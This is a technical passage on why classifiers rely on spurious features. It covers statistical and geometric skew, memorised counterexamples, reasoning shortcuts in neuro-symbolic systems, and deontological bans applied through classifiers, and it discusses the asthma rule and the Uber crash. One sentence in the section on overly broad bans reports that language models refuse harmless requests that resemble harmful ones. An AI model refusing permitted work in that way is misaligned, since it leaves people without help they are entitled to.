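If the collector fills both empty cells, the two-weight classifier should in principle recover completely. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training photograph a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. With both cells filled, those weights are 1 for shape and 0 for background, however large a is and however rare the counterexamples. Logistic regression approaches this classifier if training continues forever and some set of weights classifies all the training data correctly.

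Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on backgrounds even in tasks where shape is easy to use and predicts the label perfectly, while the background sometimes points to the wrong label. Simplicity bias and imperfect core features can't explain those cases. The paper identifies two other causes, statistical skew and geometric skew.

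Statistical skew arises because training stops in finite time. Let p be the share of training photographs with the familiar background. The first step of gradient descent gives shape and background weights in the ratio 1 to a(2p − 1). If one photograph in a thousand is a counterexample and a is 2, the ratio is almost exactly the 1 to 2 it would be with no counterexamples. The first step alone would classify counterexamples correctly only if they made up more than 37.5 per cent of the data. Later steps correct the error, since the photographs the classifier still gets wrong have the most influence on the weights. But the adjustments shrink as the overall error falls, so the background weight persists.

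This can take a very long time. Suppose a is 1, one photograph in a thousand is a counterexample, and training runs continuously with a loss that falls exponentially as the score improves. The background weight is still about 75 per cent of the shape weight after 1,000 units of training time, and about 31 per cent after 1,000,000 units. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without geometric skew, the background's share of the score shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of training time and is larger for stronger correlations.

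They tested this by making two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. This added no new distinct images, so any change in the classifier had to come from how often each image appeared. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with an added coloured line.

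Geometric skew remains no matter how long training lasts. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of real images by core features such as shape, probably because a larger set contains more difficult examples. Separating a few counterexamples by shape therefore takes only small weights. The classifier can use the background for most images and add a small correction for the counterexamples, which requires smaller weights overall than separating every image by shape.

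Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed to separate all the images. The paper proves that the classifier's weight on a spurious feature of size 1, such as the background, is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 1/25, this weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background changes an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image that had scored 1. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the classifier stops using the background. In an experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on images with reversed backgrounds fell steadily as the training correlation rose from none to complete.

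In this restricted class of tasks, a linear classifier trained on data with neither skew does not rely on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of this reliance in harder tasks and deeper networks.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the extreme case, a classifier can correct for counterexamples by memorising them one by one. A maximum-margin classifier minimises the sum of its squared weights, and a simple calculation shows when memorising gives a smaller sum than learning the target concept. Suppose shape is a weak feature, with value ±1/4, and background is a strong one, with value ±1. Each photograph also has a small detail that no other photograph shares, such as a particular arrangement of branches, which contributes a feature of size 1. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out these details for the familiar photographs.

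The classifier needs a weight of 4 to give every photograph a score of at least 1 using only shape, which adds 16 to the penalty. Using the background instead takes a weight of 1 and adds only 1 to the penalty, but it gives every counterexample a score of −1. Raising each of those scores to 1 requires a weight of 2 on that photograph's identifying detail, which adds another 4 to the penalty.

| Counterexamples in the training data | Cost of using shape | Cost of using background and memorising the counterexamples |
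|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 16 | 41 |

With three counterexamples, the background rule still scores better on the training objective than the correct rule. The best solution mixes the two, but it also switches from mislabeling new counterexamples to labeling them correctly between three and four training counterexamples. Below that point, the classifier labels every training photograph correctly, including the counterexamples, but still mislabels a new wolf on grass. Perfect accuracy on the training counterexamples is therefore no evidence that the classifier has stopped using the spurious rule.

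A larger network can usually tell individual images apart more easily. If the identifying details had size 2 instead of 1, memorising a counterexample would add only 1 to the total, and it would take 16 counterexamples to make shape the better choice. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models can do worse on minority groups because they tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In their experiments on two image datasets, making a model much larger than it needed to be to fit the training data improved average accuracy but could reduce accuracy on the minority groups. The effect depended on the relative sizes of the groups and on how clearly the spurious feature indicated the label. Removing majority examples helped, but giving minority examples more weight did not.

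*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found the same pattern in an artificial task with a perfect core feature and an enlarged spurious one. The trained network used the spurious feature for the examples where it predicted the label and overfitted the rest. When the correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy was worse than guessing. The final training loss was about a billionth, so training had not stopped too early to find a good fit. The paper attributes the result to standard training's tendency to favour the maximum-margin classifier.

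Noise can also defeat counterexamples, as Weiss (1995) showed for older methods in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*. Suppose wolves on snow are 100 times as common as huskies on snow, and the data record the wrong muzzle length for 2 per cent of animals. For every real husky on snow, about two wolves then look exactly like one but are labelled "wolf". A learner that follows the majority will misclassify huskies on snow because it cannot distinguish them from these mismeasured wolves, not because it has memorised them. Weiss trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, on artificial data with 5 per cent noise of this kind. The error rate was about 16 per cent for the most common cases and 36 per cent for the rarest.

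### Adding counterexamples step by step

The calculations suggest that both the number and the proportion of counterexamples matter. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) added counterexamples in stages to measure their effect. The task was to label sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The core feature was one of four patterns, ranging in difficulty from the presence of the number 1 to two equal numbers side by side.

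The initial 200,000 training sequences had either both features or neither, so the two were perfectly correlated. The researchers then added up to 100,000 negative counterexamples, which had a 2 but not the core feature (like huskies on snow), and up to 100,000 positive ones, which had the core feature but no 2 (like wolves on grass). They trained 1,191 small networks, about three for each combination of the four patterns and ten levels of each kind of counterexample.

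The number of counterexamples needed depended on the core feature. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the networks learned it even with one negative counterexample for every 10,000 sequences that had both features. When the core feature was adjacent equal numbers, a one-to-one ratio was not enough. The networks stopped relying on the 2 but didn't learn to use the equal numbers properly unless the data also contained very many positive counterexamples.

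Each kind of counterexample mainly corrected its own kind of error. Across all the networks, adding negative counterexamples improved accuracy on new negative counterexamples but had no significant effect on accuracy on positive ones. For the hardest pattern, when the data had ten or fewer positive counterexamples, adding negative ones didn't help the networks recognise the core feature in sequences without a 2, however many were added.

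Adding a small number of counterexamples sometimes did harm. Accuracy on sequences with the core feature rose as positive counterexamples were added, up to about 2,000, or 1 per cent of the initial data, but accuracy on sequences without it stayed level or fell. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a move from one spurious rule to another, with the networks giving more positive answers to sequences without a 2 whether or not the core feature was present. Beyond that point, accuracy on all four kinds of sequence began to rise. Someone who added a few hundred counterexamples and tested the network only on more of the same kind would see an improvement and miss the new errors.

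The initial dataset was always the same size, so it is unclear whether the turning point depends on the number of counterexamples (2,000) or their proportion (1 per cent). The two explanations for lingering spurious rules differ on this. In the memorisation calculation, only the number of distinct counterexamples matters, so adding familiar photographs changes nothing. Under statistical skew, the proportion matters, as the experiment with duplicated images confirmed. If both operate, a larger dataset needs more counterexamples, though perhaps not proportionally more.

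### Counterexamples in natural language inference

Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, provides a less artificial test. In many pairs where the first sentence implies the second, the two share most of their words, so word overlap can serve as a spurious feature. "Man bites dog" contains every word of "dog bites man" but does not imply it. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a test set of sentence pairs generated from templates, to test whether classifiers rely on word overlap. BERT, an early pretrained language model, relied on it after further training on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Adding counterexamples similar to those in HANS to the training data made BERT much more accurate on HANS.

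This result is encouraging, but the added examples resembled the test examples and were easy to produce. Jha and colleagues point out that templates can easily generate pairs in which the sentences share words but the first doesn't imply the second. Pairs in which the first sentence implies the second but shares no words with it probably need human writers. Most of the applied work that Jha and colleagues reviewed had added only the first kind. In their synthetic experiments, adding only that kind worked well when the core feature was easy to extract and poorly when it was hard. The meaning of a sentence is presumably much harder to extract than the words it shares with another.

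### A few examples can teach a spurious rule

Although it may take thousands of counterexamples to change a classifier's rule, a classifier can learn a spurious rule from a handful of images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed visual pattern to only a few training images of one class, using three standard datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than ten percentage points.

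Altering one to three training images was enough for a clear increase when the pattern was strong random noise spread across the image. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Accuracy on test images from other classes with the pattern added began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered images. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small squares in a corner, which is consistent with the finding that larger features are more available.

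The researchers then looked for the same effect with natural backgrounds, using about 56,000 photographs labeled by both object and setting. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back ten images of a single class in that setting. In five of nine trials, adding these images caused the classifier to mistake significantly more of the other objects in that setting for the chosen class. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining did not reliably prevent the error.

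These spurious features were rare, but every training image with the pattern or setting belonged to one class. A large dataset can have many such features, including unusual settings and camera marks, each appearing in only a few images. In the same dataset, it may take thousands of counterexamples to weaken a spurious rule that most of the images support. The two findings are compatible because the difficulty of weakening a rule depends on how many images support it and how hard the alternative is to learn.

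### Scale and prior training

Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks, which can compute more complicated features, solve the problem. Sagawa and colleagues found that greater size could make performance on minority groups worse, and in Dasgupta and colleagues' two-feature task larger networks relied more on similarity to training examples. Yang and colleagues found, however, that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare spurious features more easily. They present this as a counterexample to Sagawa and colleagues' observation, but the two studies measure different things. Sagawa and colleagues studied a spurious feature present in most of the data, where a large network can keep the spurious rule by memorising the exceptions, whereas Yang and colleagues' data contained no exceptions to memorise.

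A spurious feature can improve held-out accuracy, as the surgeons' ink marks did, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this for a simplified setting. An engineer who chooses the model size and settings with the best held-out accuracy may therefore choose a classifier that relies more on the background.

Prior training changes which features are easy to extract, so it can change which rule a classifier learns when features are completely correlated. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied methods that train several classifiers to fit the same data while disagreeing on unlabelled images, in the hope that one of them will learn the target concept. The performance of these methods depended heavily on the network's design and prior training. On standard tests that included Waterbirds,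 replacing the best combination with the second best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best choice also varied with the unlabelled images, so the network that did best on one problem may not do best on another. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to the availability of the background in Waterbirds.

More recent evidence about scale comes from language models. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of 20,000 fictional people, linked some surnames to attributes such as birthplace, and controlled how often the surname determined the attribute. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on some of these people, then asked the models about people who were in the training data and people who were not. The models had also seen examples that taught them to answer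 "I don't know" about the absent people.

As the link between surname and attribute became stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. They also answered "I don't know" less often when asked about unknown people. Larger models showed the same decline. No general rule gives a person's true birthplace, so in this task, unlike in recognising wolves, the designers want the models to memorise individuals. The larger models' greater capacity to memorise should have helped, but they still relied on surnames.

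Wang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. They estimated how strongly a question and an answer were associated from how often the people, places and things in both appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, the models gave higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment, because the researchers did not control the training data and shared Wikipedia articles are only a rough proxy for a spurious correlation. They also did not compare smaller and larger versions of the same commercial model, so the direct evidence that scale fails to help comes from models of up to 1 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

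## Rule-based systems that reason with learned concepts

The classifiers described so far turn an input directly into a decision. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network instead outputs concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed logical rules then derive a decision from them. The rules may encode traffic law, a safety requirement or a moral duty. Some designs guarantee that every decision follows from the network's output and the rules.

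Having people write the decision rule seems to leave less room for a spurious one, but it protects only the step from concepts to decision. If the network outputs "red light" when there is a pedestrian in front of the car, the system applies the rules correctly to a false premise.

Engineers usually train such a system on correct decisions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training then favours any assignment of meanings to the network's outputs that leads to the right decisions. Researchers call a wrong assignment that still leads to the right decisions a reasoning shortcut.

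### Pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Each can be present or absent, so there are four kinds of scene. Suppose the network can map each kind of scene to any of the four combinations of outputs, which gives 4^4 = 256 possible mappings. To make the correct decision, the network must output "neither" for a scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, since any other output would stop the car. For each of the other three kinds of scene, it can give any output except "neither". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always lead to the correct decision, but only one of them is the intended mapping, which identifies both pedestrians and red lights correctly.

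Whenever there is a pedestrian, one of the other 26 will output only "red light". This does no harm under the original rule. But suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on under its rules.

| Actual scene | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Outputs that fit the car's rule | Outputs that fit both rules |
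|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |

Of the 27 mappings, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight would only make it stop needlessly at red lights, and four would always give the right decision.

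The car's training data may contain thousands of examples of all four scenes and still have no counterexample to these mappings, because a pedestrian and a red light always require the same action. The data lacks a case in which they require different actions, such as an ambulance in an emergency, which should go if it faces only a red light and stop if it faces only a pedestrian. Training on both the car's rule and the ambulance's rule reduces the 27 mappings to four. These differ only in whether the network also outputs "red light" when there is a pedestrian, which doesn't change the action under either rule. A third rule that depended on the red light alone, such as a requirement to log every red light, would leave only the intended mapping.

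Scenes missing from the training data make the problem worse. If the data never include a pedestrian without a red light, that scene can map to any of the four outputs, and the number of mappings that fit the data rises to 36. Under nine of them, the car would keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out at a green light.

A 2026 survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describes two further consequences. The system's explanation that it stopped for a red light may be false. And a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is only a proof about the output named "pedestrian", whatever that output detects. The survey suggests that engineers overlook the error because a symbol in ordinary logic programming means what the programmer intended by its name, and they expect the same of a symbol whose meaning comes from training.

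### The definition and the count

For an image x, the network gives each combination of concepts c a probability, p(c | x), and the rules assign each combination one decision, β(c). The probability of a decision is the sum of p(c | x) over the combinations that lead to it. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log probability of the correct decision. Marconato and colleagues formally define a reasoning shortcut as any p(c | x) that reaches this maximum on the training data but does not match the true concepts. The definition excludes mistakes that better training on the same data would correct.

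Let α be a mapping from the true combination of concepts g to the network's output α(g). The mapping fits the data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. Each mapping that fits is a solution, including the intended one. The car's rule has 27 solutions.

The counting theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts unambiguously and that the rules give exactly one decision for each combination of concepts. It counts only mappings that always give the same output for the same true combination. A network can also mix these mappings. For example, whenever the car has to stop, the network can output "pedestrian" with certainty and "red light" with a probability of one half, and the car still stops every time. If at least two mappings fit, there are infinitely many such mixtures.

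The number of solutions depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's design. If each concept has its own detector, whose output depends only on whether that concept is present, then only the intended mapping satisfies the car's rule, because a detector that failed to respond to pedestrians would miss those at green lights. But even with separate detectors, if the data never show a pedestrian without a red light, a detector that never outputs "pedestrian" also fits.

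### Evidence from digits and street scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on pairs of handwritten digits. They gave the systems the rule for addition but labelled each pair only with its sum, so the systems had to learn to recognise the digits themselves. The training data contained every possible pair. Among networks that fitted the data almost perfectly, between 83 and 100 per cent had learned a reasoning shortcut, depending on the method. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

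They then reduced the training data to 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Processing the digits separately was no longer enough for a system to learn them correctly. One method got almost every sum right but almost every digit wrong, with F1 scores of 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. The F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

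Adding a second task helped in the same way as the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, was trained on a small dataset with only three different pairs of digits. Its F1 score for digits was 0.0 when it learned only from sums, 37.6 when it learned only from products, and 99.8 when it learned from both.

The evidence from real driving is less clear. BDD-OIA contains dashcam images, about 16,000 of them for training, labeled with four actions and 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts when it learned from the actions alone. Adding concept labels raised its concept score to 60.5 and lowered its action score to 68.2. A network that learned concepts only from concept labels scored 60.3 for concepts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images or faulty labels. Reasoning shortcuts more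 plausibly explain the 21-point difference between training with and without concept labels. The concept labels needed for left turns were often wrong, and adding them did not prevent shortcuts for that action.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of such tasks with a program that counts the possible mappings before anyone trains a network. For the rule "all three bits are 1", the program finds six mappings even when the data contain every combination, because the three bits can be in any order. For the rule "an odd number of the three bits are 1", it finds 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the count for this second rule rises to 192.

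The researchers also tested the ambulance example. They trained five systems on computer-generated street scenes under the ordinary traffic rules, then tested them with rules that let an emergency vehicle pass red lights. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

| System | Concepts | Actions, ordinary rules | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 49 | 80 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (another neuro-symbolic method) | 46 | 82 | 72 |
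| Concept bottleneck model (learns a simple rule from concepts to actions) | 61 | 60 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 44 | 93 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions | 43 | 90 | 81 |

Every system did worse under the ambulance rules, but concept scores didn't predict how much worse. The CLIP-based network had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop. The comparison is imperfect because the concept bottleneck model had concept labels for about 700 images, and because the last two systems have no explicit concepts, so the researchers estimated them with a separate, somewhat noisy method. The results are consistent with reasoning shortcuts causing harm when the rules change, but they don't rule out other causes.

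### Labelling a few concepts

If the training data contain every combination, labelling every concept in every image removes all the wrong mappings. For BDD-OIA this would take about 338,000 labels. Two recent approaches are designed to work with far fewer.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The network represents each image as a point in a mathematical space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled images. The system classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. When it learns from an image without concept labels, it adjusts according to both the rules and the nearby prototypes. A labelled image of a 3 is a counterexample to any mapping that turns 3s into another digit, and the prototype extends that image's influence to similar images.

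One labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on the task with only even pairs and odd pairs. Training an ordinary network first on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies raised it only to 55. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 25 to 94, but training first on labelled images and altered copies raised it to 91, so most of that gain came from the labels rather than the prototypes. The labels also had to cover every concept, since the score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 42 when two had none.

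Prototypes helped much less on BDD-OIA. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images, which raised the concept score from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The system did merge fewer distinct concepts into one. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog on the same dataset, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theoretical result assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for a concept such as "obstacle", which covers objects that look very different.

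The other approach is to ask a person what selected outputs of the network are supposed to mean. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino work out how many of these label queries a system needs. In their example, four outputs, A, B, C and D, stand for the digits 0 to 3, with a different digit for each. The rules require that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. If a person answers that A means 0, then D must mean 3, and only two assignments remain. Asking what B means then leaves only one.

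More generally, suppose there are r concepts and the rules leave k + 1 possible assignments. Each answer can take at most r values, so in the worst case the system needs at least log_r(k + 1) queries, rounded up. In the example, log_4(8) = 1.5, so it needs at least two. It never needs more queries than the number of outputs on which the assignments disagree, which is four in the example. The queries resemble a teaching set, except that whoever chooses them does not know the answers in advance.

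Takemura and colleagues also tested a procedure that removes wrong assignments by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. On a simplified version of BDD-OIA, their program reached its preset limit of 10,000 wrong assignments. The procedure had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs, so it saved no effort. The researchers used a few artificial examples instead of the full dataset, and more data might rule out some of the wrong assignments without any queries.

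The limits on the number of queries also assume that each output stands for a different concept. This excludes a common error in which one output detects both pedestrians and red lights while another detects nothing. Even under this assumption, checking whether a set of rules allows any wrong assignment is coNP-complete, so the check can be slow for large sets of rules.

### Learning the rules as well

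Some systems learn both the concepts and the rules that turn them into decisions. Errors in the concepts and rules can cancel out, so that the decisions are still correct. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). In their example, a system learns whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Its training data contain pairs in which both digits are even, both are odd, or the first is odd and the second even, but no pairs in which the first is even and the second odd.

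The intended solution recognises both digits, adds them and checks whether the sum is odd. A simpler solution outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtracts the second number from the first. This gives 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1, which are all correct. For the missing kind of pair, an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is wrong. With a small range of digits, the researchers counted 64 reasoning shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 joint reasoning shortcuts when the system also had to learn the rule.

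The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on these data. It scored 99 on new pairs of the kinds seen in training and 1 on pairs with an even digit first, which were missing from training. Labelling all the digits raised the score on the missing pairs only to 40, because the data still had no examples of the rule for those pairs. Training the rule separately on the true digits and answers left the score at 1. Doing both raised it to 97. Even then, the learned rule averaged only 69 on the missing pairs when the researchers gave it the true digits, and this score varied widely between runs.

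Learning the rules is safer when the data exclude joint shortcuts. For example, no joint shortcuts exist when a system learns addition from all pairs of digits, labelled with their exact sums, and processes each digit separately. One method that learned both concepts and rule from such data scored 98 for digits and 100 for the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if no joint shortcut with fixed outputs exists, every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, or an equivalent pair, such as one with the concepts renamed. The proof makes the same two assumptions as the earlier count, and also assumes that a model can't improve its predictions by dividing probability between combinations of concepts that lead to different decisions.

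### The asthma rule

A rule can also be wrong when its concepts are correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the 1990s that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat others at home. One method learned readable if-then rules from hospital records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

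In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk might have sent them home, removing the care that had kept their death rate low.

The deaths and recoveries were recorded accurately, but they were outcomes after treatment. To decide whom to send home, doctors needed to know what would happen without intensive care. The data lacked counterexamples, in this case patients with asthma who had received only ordinary care. Few such patients would have appeared in additional records or a held-out test set from hospitals with the same policy.

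The project's most accurate method was a neural network. It ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have corrected for asthma, but they did not know what similar errors the network might have learned.

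Doctors caught the asthma rule because it explicitly linked a familiar condition to lower risk. They could compare it with what they knew about how asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and how hospitals treated such patients. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model, which shows each feature's effect as a separate graph. This model also associated asthma with lower risk, and an expert could correct this by editing the asthma graph.

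This kind of check works only if the words in a rule have their usual meanings. "Asthma" came from patients' records, so doctors knew what it meant. In a car driven by a neuro-symbolic system, the rule "stop at a red light" would look right to any reviewer even if the output named "red light" also detected pedestrians. The reviewer must also know enough to find a rule suspicious. Doctors might not notice if a treatment had distorted the apparent risk of a less familiar condition.

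### The Uber crash

Hand-written rules can also have gaps. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

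The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Other design choices made the changing classifications more dangerous. The system predicted an object's path partly from its class, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed its response for one second. Engineers had added this delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms.

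The NTSB's findings therefore suggest that the failure came mainly from the system's hand-written design. More training images would not have removed the delay or made the system keep an object's earlier positions. A shortage of images of people pushing bicycles across dark roads might explain the unstable classifications. But the investigation did not establish what the training data contained, so the evidence does not support the claim that the car failed because that data included no jaywalkers.

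The crash also had causes other than the software. The NTSB found that it probably happened because the safety operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay.

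## Moral duties and prohibitions applied through a classifier

Engineers can also give a decision system moral prohibitions as fixed rules. Philosophers call a moral theory deontological if it includes constraints, which are bans on certain kinds of act that hold even when the banned act would have the best consequences. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, counts a theory as having a constraint against lying if it forbids telling one lie now to prevent several lies later. An absolutist theory has constraints with no exceptions.

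A deontological decision system is a program that rejects any act of a forbidden kind, whatever its benefits, and chooses among the remaining acts on other grounds. To apply a ban on murder, the program needs a way to determine whether an act is murder. A classifier usually does this, because real situations reach the program as images, text or records. Gaps in the classifier's training data then cause the system to misapply the ban.

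### Principles and test propositions

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a design that separates the moral part of a decision from the factual part. People supply the moral principles and defend them by argument, because data about how people behave cannot show how they ought to behave. Machine learning is used only to establish facts. They point out that even "Thou shalt not kill" cannot be applied to an act until someone knows the relevant facts about it.

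The system judges action plans, which have the form "if these reasons apply, do this". From each plan, a principle yields a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. In one of their examples, someone plans to steal from a shop display whenever she wants an item and can get away with taking it. The generalisation principle requires her to be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while her own reasons still held. If C stands for the reasons and A for the act, agent a must be able to believe that the following is possible:

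for every x, C(x) leads x to do A(x); and C(a); and A(a).

If everyone stole for these reasons, shops would add security and she could no longer get away with it. The test proposition is therefore false, and the plan is unethical. The same test rules out using an ambulance's siren on every trip just to arrive sooner, if drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this.

Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Records of ordinary traffic would be a poor way to find out how drivers would react to universal misuse of sirens. If ambulances mostly use their sirens in emergencies, the records will show drivers giving way and contain no example of such misuse. A classifier trained on them could predict that drivers will always give way to sirens, and the system would then approve the plan. Applying the generalisation principle requires predicting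 what would happen if everyone did something that few people now do, and data about current behaviour will often not cover that case.

### Bans that are too narrow or too broad

In *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines engineers training an AI by rewarding acceptable plans and penalising unacceptable ones, with no examples that involve children. The AI might learn not to murder adults without learning that the ban also covers children. Alexander distinguishes this from ignorance about the world, such as not realising that food laced with arsenic kills people. A more capable AI would probably know about arsenic, but the AI in his example already knows that children are human, so knowing more about them would not extend the ban.

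If the positive examples of "murder" in the training data include no murders of children, the learned ban is too narrow, just as the learned concept of a wolf was too narrow without examples of wolves on grass. The example is hypothetical, and a network with extensive prior training might well treat murders of adults and children alike. Gaps in less familiar cases, such as deaths that result from a long chain of events, seem more likely to cause problems.

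A ban can also be too broad. Kim and colleagues' principle of respect for autonomy forbids plans that conflict with another person's ethical plans unless that person has given informed consent. In their example, a pedestrian starts to cross a road to catch a bus without noticing an approaching car, and a bystander forcibly pulls him back. The bystander does not violate his autonomy, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

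Suppose a classifier learns to recognise violations of autonomy from data in which every forcible grab is an assault and all permitted contact is gentle. The rule "any forcible grab is a violation" fits every example. A robot that relied on this classifier to avoid violating autonomy would not pull a pedestrian out of traffic. The data lacks rescues, which involve force but are not violations, and adding more examples of assault would not help. Language models make a similar error when they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

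### Absolute bans compared with weighing outcomes

Errors that make bans too broad generally affect deontological systems more than systems that weigh harms and benefits. Suppose the classifier gives the rescue a 90 per cent probability of violating the pedestrian's autonomy. If a system that weighs outcomes counts a violation as a harm of 100, the expected harm is 90, and the system would still pull him back if it valued his life at more than 90. A system that bans any act it classifies as a violation would not pull him back, however much it valued his life.

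This difference is smaller for less strict forms of deontology. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes moderate deontology, in which the reasons against causing harm are much stronger, but not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. On this view, killing one person to save one other is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. In threshold deontology, a ban stops applying once the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. In both cases, a large enough benefit can outweigh a mistaken classification.

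The other argument concerns systems that search through many possible plans. Suppose a planner generates 1,000 forbidden plans, and the classifier has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 forbidden plans, it rises to more than 99 per cent. The planner then chooses the most valuable plan that has passed. If fraud is more profitable than honest business, the planner may well choose a fraudulent plan even if only one has passed.

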